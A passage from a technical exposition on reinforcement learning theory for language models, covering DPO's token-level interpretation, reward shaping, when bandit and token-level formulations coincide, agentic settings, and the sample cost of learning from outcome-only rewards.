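The right-hand side is the optimal advantage in the regularised problem, which is the reward for the token plus the change in the value of the prefix. Summing it over a response cancels the intermediate values, because each one is added at one token and subtracted at the next. This leaves the total reward minus V* at the prompt. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so V* cancels just as β log Z(x) did, and the result is exactly the DPO loss.

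The cancellation needs deterministic transitions. *DPO Meets PPO* identifies where the argument uses this assumption. If the next state were random, the difference between its expected value and its actual value would remain at every token. This doesn't happen when the model only generates text, but it does in a conversation with an unpredictable user. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, which introduced the XPO algorithm, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to any process with a random starting state and deterministic transitions after it, even if the learner does not know those transitions.

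In the toy problem, with the optimal policy found above, the token log-ratios multiplied by β are as follows.

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | −0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| ab | −0.37 | 0 | −0.37 |
| ba | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.63 |
| bb | +0.26 | −0.63 | −0.37 |

The total for the correct response is exactly 1 higher than the total for each wrong one, which matches the difference in the verifier's scores. The three wrong responses have equal totals, but the whole loss occurs at the first token in aa and ab and at the second in bb. Training on whole-answer comparisons can thus produce a model whose token probabilities divide credit among the tokens, even though no one specified that division.

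Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also used the token reading to justify beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If log-ratios encode optimal advantages, searching for a probable response amounts to searching for a high-reward one. In summarising Reddit posts, keeping five partial summaries instead of one improved win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

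### Why these are not the true token rewards

It is tempting to take the table's entries as the real worth of each token. An older result about decision processes explains why they are not. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to help a learner along. Careless additions can backfire, because the learner may collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. One kind of addition is always safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and set

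r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a complete response, the potentials cancel in pairs, just as the values did. If Φ is 0 for finished responses, the total reward changes only by −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, with or without a KL penalty, and so do the predicted preferences. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except rescaling, can make the wrong policy optimal in some decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

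If two ways of assigning rewards to tokens give every response the same total, one is a shaped version of the other. The potential Φ(s) is the difference between the rewards they accumulate on the way to s, and it is well defined because only one path in the token tree leads to s. Every division of a final score among tokens is therefore a shaped version of the terminal reward, with one free number, Φ(s), for each unfinished prefix s after the prompt.

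For the toy verifier, one assignment of rewards to tokens gives nothing until the end. Another gives 0.5 for starting with b, then 0.5 for a or −0.5 for a second b. A third gives −7 for starting with b, then 8 for a or 7 for b. All three give ba a total of 1 and every other response 0, so no number of whole-answer scores or comparisons can distinguish them.

DPO's log-ratios correspond to the potential Φ = V*, which depends on β and the reference model as well as the task. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the credit for starting with b from 0.26 to 0.07, even though the verifier is the same. As β grows very large, the entries approach the ordinary advantages of the starting model, which for ba are +0.25 for b and then +0.5 for a. The same ambiguity exists in the network's logits if they represent a Q-function. Adding one constant to all the logits at a prefix changes the implied token rewards but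 not the token probabilities.

The division can still be useful. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. This follows from reward shaping, because the advantage is the original reward shaped with the policy's own value function as the potential. They also showed that the Q-function can fail in the same role. Suppose that a response starting with c always scores 0.6, while one starting with d scores 1 after the right second token and 0 otherwise, and that the current policy finds the right token 10% of the time. The Q-values sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the c response and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the best d response, so the worse response gets the higher total. Subtracting the value of each prefix restores the correct order.

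People's judgments add another ambiguity. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), if people choose by regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, then a model fitted on the assumption that they compare total rewards learns optimal advantages instead. Comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt cannot show which way people choose, because total reward and total optimal advantage then differ only by a constant.

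There is some evidence that trained models assign credit to sensible tokens, but it is limited. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The token scores of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers present this and two similar cases as qualitative observations. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of such scores through a training run and found limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the end. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that training can also lower the score of a response that means the same as a preferred one but shares few of its words, because these scores depend on specific tokens.

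## When the two models describe the same problem

In the toy problem, reweighting whole responses and working backwards token by token led to the same policy. The two methods also agree whenever a language model writes one answer to a prompt and receives one score for it. Each step of the proof relies on an assumption that fails in some real training setups.

### The proof

Suppose the contextual bandit and the token-level decision process share a prompt, a finite vocabulary, a length limit, a score r(x, y), a reference model and a penalty strength β. The claim is that any language model then has the same J, expected reward minus the KL penalty, in both. If so, they also have the same best policy.

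The first step is to check that both descriptions offer the same choice of policies. A token-level policy fixes a distribution over responses, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives π(y | x). The reverse also works. Take any distribution P over complete responses, write P(s) for the total probability of the responses that begin with prefix s, and set

π(a | s) = P(s followed by a) / P(s)

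Multiplying these fractions along a response cancels every intermediate term and leaves P(y). If P(s) is 0, the next-token probabilities can be chosen arbitrarily, because the policy never reaches that prefix.

In the token-level model, the last token earns r(x, y) and every earlier token earns 0, so the total reward along a path through the token tree is r(x, y). The policy follows that path with probability π(y | x). The bandit model gives the answer y the same reward and the same probability, so the policy's expected reward is equal in both models.

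The penalty agrees too, because it splits into one share per token, as in the previous section:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ Σ KL(π(· | s_t), π_ref(· | s_t)) ]

The right-hand side adds up the divergences between next-token distributions at each prefix, weighted by how often the policy reaches that prefix. For the regularised optimum of the toy problem, the divergence between whole-response distributions is 0.144. The next-token divergence is 0.057 at the first token, 0 after the prefix a, and 0.131 after the prefix b, which the policy reaches two thirds of the time. The weighted sum is 0.057 + 2/3 × 0.131 = 0.144.

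This completes the proof for the objective, so the closed-form solutions must also agree. Unrolling the recursion for V* shows how. For any prefix s, exp(V*(s)/β) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. At the prompt, this average is Z, the normaliser from the bandit formula. Each next-token probability is the reference probability times the average after adding the token divided by the average before it. Over a full response, these ratios multiply to exp(r/β)/Z. With exp(1/β) = 3, the two toy calculations compare as follows.

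| Response | Whole response reweighted | First token × second token |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.10/1.5 = 0.067 | 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067 |
| ab | 0.40/1.5 = 0.267 | 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267 |
| ba | 0.75/1.5 = 0.500 | 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.500 |
| bb | 0.25/1.5 = 0.167 | 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.167 |

The two models also give the same REINFORCE update for every sampled response if they use the same baseline. The bandit version multiplies each token's gradient by the score minus the baseline. The token-level version replaces the score with the reward still to come, which equals the score at every token because all the reward comes at the end. Cai derives the bandit formula from the token-level policy gradient in this way, using the deterministic transitions.

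With a KL penalty on each token, the two learners' updates agree only on average. When the token-level learner updates a token, it leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, while the bandit learner includes them. Those penalties are already fixed when the model samples the later token, so they act as a baseline, which changes the variance of the update but not its average.

### What the equivalence means

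Foster and colleagues state in a footnote that known, deterministic transitions make the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that the usual decision process is degenerate because token generation only constructs the arm that the learner pulls. They trace this to the assumptions that states are just the actions so far and that training splits the final reward evenly across the tokens. They also argue from these assumptions that such training amounts to a kind of supervised learning.

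The proof above does not depend on giving every token the same advantage. Algorithms such as GRPO do this, but a learner that estimates a separate advantage for each token still maximises the same J. The two models therefore describe the same problem, but their equivalence does not determine which algorithm solves it best.

The equivalence removes one advantage that decision processes usually have. A walker on a grid who steps right or up 20 times can take about a million routes but can occupy only 231 positions, because many routes pass through the same position. A learner that records what it finds at each position can reuse that information for every route through it. Text generation doesn't offer this saving, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix.

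Xie and colleagues express this in terms of coverability, which measures how well a single data distribution can cover everything the policies in a class might do. Covering individual states and actions can be much easier than covering complete paths, but in the token-level process the two coverability measures are equal. A theorist needs further structure to gain from the token-level description, such as a rule that treats differently worded prefixes as the same state.

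### Dropping the premises one at a time

The equivalence requires six assumptions. Generation always starts from the prompt, both descriptions use the same set of policies, and the reward and penalty are calculated over the whole response. There is no discounting, the policy has access to the full prefix, and appending a token has a known, deterministic result.

A training program can save a half-written answer and generate several continuations from it. The bandit protocol does not allow this, because every answer starts from the prompt. Continuing from a saved partial answer leaves the objective unchanged but gives the learner another way to gather information. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, it can reduce the computation needed.

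**The same policies**

Some theorists define a bandit's policies in terms of features of the complete response. Such a policy always has next-token probabilities in principle, but Foster and colleagues note that it may have no explicit token-by-token form that a program could sample from.

**Counting over the whole response.** Dividing the KL penalty by the response's length breaks this premise, as does one common way of implementing the penalty. According to Lambert, many PPO implementations subtract the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while many GRPO implementations compute advantages from the score alone and add a per-token KL term to the loss. If an implementation of the second type differentiates the KL term only at the prefixes it has sampled, its gradient omits the effect of early tokens on later penalties.

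In the toy problem, such a program still learns to choose token a after b with probability 3/4. For the first token, however, it values b at the full 75% chance of success and leaves out the penalty for the second token. It therefore chooses b with probability 0.695 instead of 0.667, and the correct response ba has probability 0.521 instead of 0.5. The error is small here, but the program no longer converges to the regularised optimum.

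One condition for the two models to describe the same problem is that the decision process does not discount the final reward. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, and each token after the first multiplies that reward by 0.9. A correct answer of T tokens receives 0.9^(T−1), which is 0.39 for 10 tokens, 0.0057 for 50 and less than a billionth for 200. A 10-token guess that is right 2% of the time averages 0.0077, more than a 50-token derivation that is always right. Training with this discount favours short answers even though the verifier's score does not depend on length.

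The discount changes the task, but a bandit with the score 0.9^(T−1) r(x, y) would still match this process. The match fails if the discount also applies to the penalties, because departing from the reference model then incurs a smaller penalty at a late token than at an early one, and the KL divergence between whole responses cannot reproduce this difference. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models use no discount. They suggest that a mild one might be a simple way to control length, which researchers have barely tested.

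The equivalence between the two formal models assumes that the language model sees the whole prefix when it picks each token. In practice, programs often cut long contexts to a fixed window. Yang and colleagues also describe agents that replace past turns with a summary, and a method called PENCIL that erases intermediate reasoning once the model has used it. In each case, the model picks its next token without seeing everything that came before. Suppose the model in the toy problem could not see its first token when choosing the second. It would have to pick *a* with the same probability after either first token, but in the regularised optimum that probability is 0.2 after *a* and 0.75 after *b*. A bandit learner could still score the finished text, but the formula for π* would give a policy that the model cannot carry out.

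### When a tool or a user writes part of the text

The assumption that transitions are known and certain fails once something other than the model adds text, such as a search engine returning a page, a program printing an error, or a user replying. The next state then depends on that text as well as on the model's own output.

Suppose the model has two commands available. The safe one always scores 0.6. The gamble calls an unreliable tool that works half the time, and scores 1 if the tool works and 0 if it fails. The reference model picks each command half the time, and exp(1/β) is again 3.

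The penalty applies only to the model's own choices. The Bellman equation therefore averages over the tool's reply first, giving the gamble an expected score of 0.5, and then exponentiates. Applying the bandit formula to whole trajectories, meaning the model's command together with the tool's reply, gives the gamble the wrong weight because it multiplies each trajectory by exp(r/β) before averaging over the two outcomes.

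| | Whole trajectories reweighted | Correct regularised choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 3^0.5 = 1.73 |
| Safe command | 3^0.6 = 1.93 | 3^0.6 = 1.93 |
| Probability of gambling | 51% | 47% |

Reweighting trajectories favours the gamble, although its expected score is lower. It triples the weight of successful tool calls relative to failed ones, so after a gamble the tool succeeds 75% of the time under the reweighted distribution. No policy can achieve this, because the tool succeeds 50% of the time whatever the model does. The average of the exponentiated scores is always at least the exponential of the average score, so this error can only make an action with a random outcome look better than it is.

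A weaker penalty makes the error much worse. At β = 0.1, trajectory reweighting makes the model gamble 96% of the time instead of the correct 27%. As β approaches 0, trajectory reweighting scores each action by its best possible outcome.

The gamble also shows why the DPO derivation needs deterministic transitions. The model writes the same words whether the gamble wins or loses, so the two outcomes have equal log-ratios. Their rewards differ by 1, so no parameters can fit both. Xie and colleagues consider the DPO objective unsuitable for random transitions without further changes.

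REINFORCE still works when the tool's replies are random. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's token probabilities and the tool's reply probabilities, and only the model's token probabilities depend on its parameters. The program multiplies the final score by the gradients of the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and leaves out the tool's tokens. On average, this gives the correct gradient of expected reward. A developer can therefore train an agent with one score per task using much the same update as for a single answer, even though the closed-form optimum over whole trajectories no longer applies.

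### What replaces the bandit for agents

If the bandit's action includes only the model's own words, the model must choose all of them before receiving any reply. *DPO Meets PPO* proves that this can lower the reward, using a two-step process. After the first step, the process moves at random to one of two states, and the second action earns 1 only if it matches the state. A policy that matches its second action to the observed state always earns 1, while any plan fixed in advance earns 0.5 on average. The paper's practical example is a model that uses an external search engine, whose results are not available when the model begins to write.

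Researchers who train agents therefore use decision processes with several turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, describes preference training on single replies as a degenerate decision process with one step and a deterministic transition, which is equivalent to a contextual bandit. For agents, the survey uses a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations of the world's true state, such as the contents of a shop's database or what a user wants.

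Some versions of this model, including the one in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), allow the world itself to be random, which matters for the equivalence.

That paper takes its example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads the current page and the history so far, then issues a search or clicks a button, and the shop returns the next page. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) instead assumes that the environment responds deterministically, with one outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn. The problem still doesn't reduce to a contextual bandit, because part of the state is hidden. An agent that doesn't know what is in the database can't predict what a search will return, even if the same search always returns the same page.

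The policy's inputs differ too. Zhang and colleagues write the agent's action as a response to the current observation, while the WebShop formulation gives the model the entire history. Using the history is safer in theory because, if the state is defined as everything the agent has seen and done, the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision process with random transitions, and the Bellman equation applies again.

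Within a single turn, the original equivalence survives. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) divides each turn into a reasoning trace and an action, and only the action goes to the environment. Until then, each token simply extends the text. A theorist can therefore treat the whole message as one action or each token as one, provided that the final score of the single-answer problem gives way to the expected value of what follows. For a history h and message y, the regularised optimum is

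π*(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) exp(Q*(h, y)/β) / Z(h)

where Q*(h, y) averages over the environment's possible replies and includes the value of all later turns. This turn-level process is a chain of bandit-like choices, each scored by its consequences as well as its immediate reward.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly. The agent must name a hidden target. It can first call tools that give noisy clues, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The best policy depends on the current probability of each possible target, the number of calls left and the remaining budget.

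Suppose, under such rules, there are two equally likely targets and one tool that is right 90% of the time, and calling the tool multiplies the reward by 0.9. The average reward is 0.5 for answering immediately, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for calling the tool and following its advice, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for calling the tool and then giving an answer chosen in advance. The call is worth making only if the agent can act on the reply, and a single-action model leaves out that possibility.

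### Is one chat reply a bandit problem?

A chatbot also has conversations with several turns, yet developers have often trained it one reply at a time. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discuss the training of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar assistants, and argue that this practice needs a justification. Rewards in a sequential task normally add up over the whole task. Maximising the score of each reply separately amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0, which ignores rewards from later turns.

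Comparisons between single replies cannot determine the discount factor, because it drops out of the formula for the judges' preferences. The fitted reward model is the same whatever the discount factor, but the best policy usually depends on it.

For example, suppose a user asks an ambiguous question, and a satisfactory answer earns a reward of 1. If the assistant guesses what the user means, its answer is satisfactory 60% of the time and the conversation ends. If it asks for clarification, that reply earns no reward, but its next one is satisfactory 95% of the time. Guessing has the higher expected immediate reward (0.6 versus 0), but asking has the higher expected reward over the whole conversation (0.95 versus 0.6).

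Knox and colleagues justify the bandit treatment by assuming that judges compare replies by regret. Under that assumption, the fitted model learns optimal advantages. In the example, the advantage is −0.35 for guessing and 0 for asking. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so looking further ahead doesn't change the choice, and the highest-scoring reply is optimal whatever the discount factor. The training procedure stays the same, but the model's scores are interpreted as advantages rather than rewards.

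This justification for treating each turn as a bandit depends on judges looking ahead, because regret includes the value of the conversation after a reply as well as the reward for the reply itself. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret fitted a set of human preferences better than total reward did. Their own simulations use artificial preferences in small grid worlds, so they do not test whether people rating chatbot replies consider later turns. The theorem also applies to a policy that simply takes the best action. With a KL penalty, the correct scores would be regularised advantages, which differ slightly from ordinary advantages. The argument does not justify the bandit treatment when a program supplies the score, since a unit test checks the submitted code and does not measure regret.

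### Is the token-level model provably better?

*DPO Meets PPO* supports its algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), with a proof that one description beats the other, which needs an explanation if the two are equivalent for single answers. The task is to find the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, with a strong language model as judge. One learner submits a response and receives the log-probability the judge assigns to the whole response, while the other receives the log-probability of each token separately.

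Suppose the judge gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), where ξ is well below H. According to the theorem, the learner with one number per response needs A^H samples, while the learner with one number per token needs A^(ξ+1). With two possible tokens (A = 2), 20 positions (H = 20) and ξ = 3, the first learner needs about a million samples and the second needs 16.

The second learner saves samples by pruning. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total cannot rise as the response grows. Once the probability of a prefix drops below A^(−ξ), every response that begins with it must be worse than the best one, so the learner can discard them all without trying them.

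The gain proved in the theorem comes from richer feedback, whichever model describes the problem. A token-level learner that receives only the total reward has no running totals to prune with, so it faces the same search through A^H responses as the bandit learner. If the bandit learner receives a list of token scores with each response, it can prune exactly as a token-level learner with those scores does. *DPO Meets PPO* describes the gap as one between "two types of reward signals" before crediting it to the token-level formulation.

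The theorem's saving also relies on token scores that reveal a bad start immediately. Assigning the entire score to the last token is a valid token-level reward, but it gives the learner no information for pruning.

A second theorem in the paper uses more realistic feedback, recorded comparisons between complete responses. Assuming that each token's reward is a weighted sum of known features, it bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the optimum. It does not show that a bandit learner would do worse. Under the same assumption, a whole response's reward is a weighted sum of its tokens' combined features, so a bandit learner using those features can fit the same weights to the same comparisons.

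The paper's experiments do show a practical benefit. RTO first trains a model with DPO on whole-response comparisons, then uses that model's token log-ratios as extra rewards for PPO, so no one has to label individual tokens. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, RTO achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. The two runs used reward models of different sizes, so the token rewards may not account for the whole difference.

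Two variants isolate the effect better. Moving all of RTO's rewards to the end token lowered the win rate to 21.1%. The other variant kept the token rewards but subtracted their sum at the last token, so that each response's total was just the ordinary reward model's score. Its win rate was 27.5%. Because the extra rewards in this variant cancel over every complete response, they are a form of reward shaping and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Spreading the reward over the tokens helped PPO optimise the objective, even when every response kept the same total score.

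## What is lost when only the final outcome is observed

PPO's benefit from token rewards is a result about one optimiser. More generally, the information lost by seeing only the total reward can be measured by how many more trajectories a learner needs than one that sees a reward at every step, even with unlimited computing time. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, which in text generation is a prompt with its full response. The horizon H is the number of steps, and the aim is to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best achievable. Most of the theorems leave out the KL penalty.

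Theorists measure rewards on different scales, which makes their rates look more different than they are. A shortfall of 1 may be trivial if each step earns between 0 and 1, because the total over H steps can reach H, but it is complete failure if the total cannot exceed 1. Dividing every reward by H converts the first scale into the second and turns a shortfall of ε into ε/H.

### Totals as equations about step rewards

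*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a decision process with S states and A actions, in which each step earns a random reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees which states and actions occurred, but only the sum of the rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a human judge could rate a self-driving car's whole journey but might refuse to rate every manoeuvre.

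Each total then gives a linear equation whose unknowns are the SA average rewards, one for each state-action pair. Suppose a walker passes the same junction twice on each trip. If going left both times earns a total of 0.4, and going left once and right once earns 0.9, then left is worth 0.2 and right 0.7, although the walker never saw a reward for a single turn. When the totals are noisy, least squares replaces exact solving.

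A policy's expected total is also linear in these unknowns, with its expected visit counts as weights. When the transitions are known, the problem is therefore a linear bandit, a bandit whose average payouts are weighted sums of known features. Efroni and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order SAH√K after K trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, so its average shortfall falls below ε after about (SAH/ε)² trajectories. Each round of this algorithm requires an intractable optimisation, so they also analyse a randomised method that runs in polynomial time but has somewhat larger regret. REINFORCE also uses only the total, but they warn that the number of samples it requires can grow exponentially with H when exploration is hard.

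These bounds do not help when the state is the whole prefix. With two possible tokens and 20 positions, there are about 2.1 million pairs of a prefix and a next token, twice the number of complete responses. Each response also ends in a pair that no other response contains, so its equation has an unknown that cannot be estimated from the totals of other responses.

A different assumption does carry over to language models. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced the sum of per-step rewards with a binary label for the whole trajectory. The probability of a positive label is a logistic function of a weighted sum of known features. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the label to a rating with several levels, on the grounds that such ratings are easy for people to give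 and carry more information than a binary label. The features describe the entire trajectory, so it makes no difference whether states are prefixes. But a contextual bandit learner can use the same features of a complete response, so the assumption gives the token-level description no advantage.

### Covering steps and covering whole trajectories

An offline learner cannot choose its own data. It receives trajectories that some policy π_off has already produced, and must use them to judge a different policy π. Two ratios measure how well the data cover π:

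C_traj(π, π_off) = max over trajectories τ of P_π(τ) / P_off(τ)

C_sa(π, π_off) = max over steps h, states s and actions a of P_π(s_h = s, a_h = a) / P_off(s_h = s, a_h = a)

C_traj is the trajectory concentrability, and C_sa is the state-action concentrability. If C_sa is 10, no state-action pair is more than ten times as likely under the policy π as in the data.

C_sa cannot exceed C_traj, because the probability of a state-action pair is a sum over the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of two such sums is at most the largest ratio between their corresponding terms. But C_sa can be far smaller. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, with one state and two actions at each step. π_off chooses each action with probability 1/2, and π always follows one fixed sequence. At each step, π's action appears in half of the data, so C_sa is 2. The full sequence has a probability of one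 in 1,048,576 under π_off, so C_traj is about a million.

When states are prefixes, C_sa and C_traj are equal. The last prefix and the last token together form the entire response, so their ratio is the ratio for the whole trajectory. In the two-token toy problem, a policy that always answers ba has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 at the first token and 1/0.25 = 4 at the second, which is also its trajectory concentrability. Any theorem that replaces C_traj with C_sa therefore loses its main benefit for token-by-token generation.

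### Converting totals into step rewards

Jia and colleagues proved such a theorem for the case where the rewards for individual steps are hidden and the learner sees only their sum, which lies between 0 and 1 and is observed without noise.

Their conversion uses least squares on half of the dataset to pick one of N candidate reward functions. The chosen function then assigns a reward to every step in the other half, and any offline algorithm designed for step rewards can run on the result.

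If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fitted function misjudges the value of any policy π by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C_sa(π, π_off) × log(N/δ) / n )

where n is the number of trajectories. An error of ε thus requires on the order of H³ C_sa log(N/δ)/ε² trajectories. In the worst case, an offline learner that sees step rewards already needs about C_sa/ε². Replacing step rewards with totals therefore costs at most a factor that is polynomial in H, apart from the logarithm. Jia and colleagues infer that any practical advantage of step-by-step feedback probably reflects weaknesses in current algorithms, not information missing from the totals.

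The basic version needs data that cover every policy the offline algorithm might return, because a fitted reward function could overrate a policy that the data barely cover. A pessimistic version assumes, for each policy, the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. It needs the data to cover only the best policy.

### Why hidden errors do little harm when paths meet

The fit uses only totals, so errors at individual steps can cancel in the data. The proof has to show that these errors also cancel, or nearly cancel, under a new policy.

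In a two-step example, the first action is left or right, and both lead to the same middle state, where the second action is up or down. If the fitted function overrates left by 0.3 and underrates right by 0.3, the second step would need an error of −0.3 after left and +0.3 after right to cancel these errors. But the second reward depends only on the middle state and the action taken there, so its error can't differ according to the first action. If the four trajectories are equally common, the mean squared error of the totals is at least 0.09, which enough data will reveal. An error goes undetected only if it cancels in every total, as when the function overrates both first actions by 0.3 and underrates both second actions by 0.3. The learner then still evaluates every policy correctly.

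In general, let f(τ) be the fitted total minus the true total. The change of trajectory measure lemma states that, up to logarithmic factors and a constant,

E_π[ f(τ)² ] ≤ H³ × C_sa(π, π_off) × E_off[ f(τ)² ]

The proof uses the Markov property, which says that the past and future are independent given the current state. At a state that appears often in the data, the error accumulated so far must be nearly constant, because if it varied, the independent future errors could not cancel the variation. Call this constant Φ(s). Between two such states s and s′, the error of a single step is close to Φ(s′) − Φ(s). These differences have the same form as reward shaping and sum to almost zero along a complete path. States without this property must be rare in the data, and π visits them at most C_sa times as often. The bound therefore accounts for the mismatch between the policies one step at a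 time, without comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories.

In a tree of prefixes, different paths never lead to the same prefix, so a fitted function can assign the second step −0.3 after left and +0.3 after right. The lemma still holds, but C_sa now equals C_traj, and a direct argument gives a tighter bound. For any f, E_π[f(τ)²] is at most C_traj × E_off[f(τ)²], with no factor of H³. A bandit learner that fits scores to complete responses can use this inequality to evaluate a policy from about C_traj log(N/δ)/ε² responses.

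Jia and colleagues apply their lemma to DPO and get a guarantee that replaces the trajectory coverage in earlier guarantees with C_sa. This can be an exponential improvement, but they note that it essentially disappears in the usual token-level setup. They expect the benefit in areas such as robotics, where many paths can lead to the same state. Observing step rewards does not necessarily help the token-level learner either, because if the whole reward arrives at the last token, the step rewards contain the same information as the total.

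### When the learner collects its own data

An online learner can try new policies, so the coverage of an existing dataset matters less than how hard the process is to cover at all. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difficulty with coverability. For a policy class Π it is

C_cov = min over distributions μ_1, …, μ_H of the max over h, s, a and π in Π of P_π(s_h = s, a_h = a) / μ_h(s, a)

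This is the smallest C_sa that one set of data distributions can achieve for every policy in the class. For the 20-step process with one state per step, it is 2, because choosing each of the two actions half the time covers every policy.

Chen and colleagues assume that the average total is between 0 and 1 and allow noise in the observed outcome. In each round, their algorithm selects a value function and a reward function together, favouring a pair that predicts a high value at the start, fits the recorded totals and nearly satisfies the Bellman equation. It then runs the corresponding policy for the first h steps and a fixed policy for the rest, once for each h from 1 to H. About C_cov d H³/ε² trajectories suffice, where d reflects the size of the function classes. This is roughly H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The classes must contain the true functions,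 and an auxiliary class must contain the result of applying a Bellman update to any candidate.

A two-step example in the paper shows that fitting the rewards first and the values afterwards can fail permanently. Both first actions earn 0.20. At the second step, action A earns 0.20 and action B earns 0.19, so A is better. An alternative reward function assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. Every trajectory that ends in B totals 0.39 under both functions. A learner that adopts the alternative function therefore chooses B, never tries A, and never observes a total that would reveal the error. The same problem exists in language model training, since a reward model fitted only to responses from the current policy may be wrong about responses that policy never produces.

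Deterministic transitions allow a simpler method. The Bellman equation then gives r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s′), so a candidate value function f already implies a score for a complete trajectory:

R_f(τ) = Σ [ f(s_h, a_h) − max over a of f(s_{h+1}, a) ]

with the maximum set to 0 after the last step. The learner fits these implied scores to the observed totals, with a bonus for value functions that promise a high reward. It needs no separate reward class and no auxiliary class, and each round uses one trajectory. DPO relies on a similar substitution when it lets log-ratios stand in for rewards.

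This second theorem fits text generation exactly, because it allows a random starting state followed by deterministic transitions, but C_cov can be very large. The policies in the theorem always take the action with the highest estimated value, so each one gives a single response to each prompt. With prefixes as states, the coverability for a prompt is the number of different responses that the policy class can produce. A class of 1,000 policies has a coverability of at most 1,000, but a class that can produce every response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens has a coverability of A^H. The guarantee is useful only if the policy class is narrow, and a narrow class helps a bandit learner in the same way.

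### Step rewards that cancel in the total

Chen and colleagues also constructed a problem in which totals are exponentially less informative than step rewards. It has two steps. The learner first picks a vector a from a list of N unit vectors in d dimensions, one of which, v, is the hidden target. The second state records the choice, and the second action has no effect. Write ⟨a, v⟩ for the inner product, a measure of similarity that equals 1 when a is the target and is at most b for every other vector on the list. The average rewards are

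step 1: [ 1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b) ] / 3

step 2: [ 1 − ⟨a, v⟩ ] / 3

With step rewards, the second reward reveals how close the choice a was to the target v, so the search becomes a linear bandit problem, which takes about d²/ε² trajectories. When only the total reward is observed, the similarity terms cancel and leave 2/3 + max(0, ⟨a, v⟩ − b)/3. If b is 2/3, the target has an average total of 0.778 and every wrong vector has 0.667. Since a near miss has the same average total as any other miss, the learner must test the vectors one after another. The number of vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension d, and in 100 dimensions it can exceed 600 million.

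The online guarantee is consistent with this result because the coverability of the problem equals N. Unlike the savings from state-action coverage, the exponential gap also holds when states are prefixes, because the second state records the first action and the transitions are deterministic, as in text generation. However, the example requires rewards that cancel almost perfectly and a very large set of actions. A token vocabulary limits the number of first actions, so the example fits a process whose steps are whole passages better than one whose steps are tokens.

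As in *DPO Meets PPO*, the saving comes from richer feedback: the second-step reward reveals a direction that the total conceals.

### What one noisy total costs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined how the amount of data needed for offline learning from total rewards grows with the horizon H. In their setting, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so totals range from 0 to H. The learner sees a noisy label in the same range whose average is the true total.

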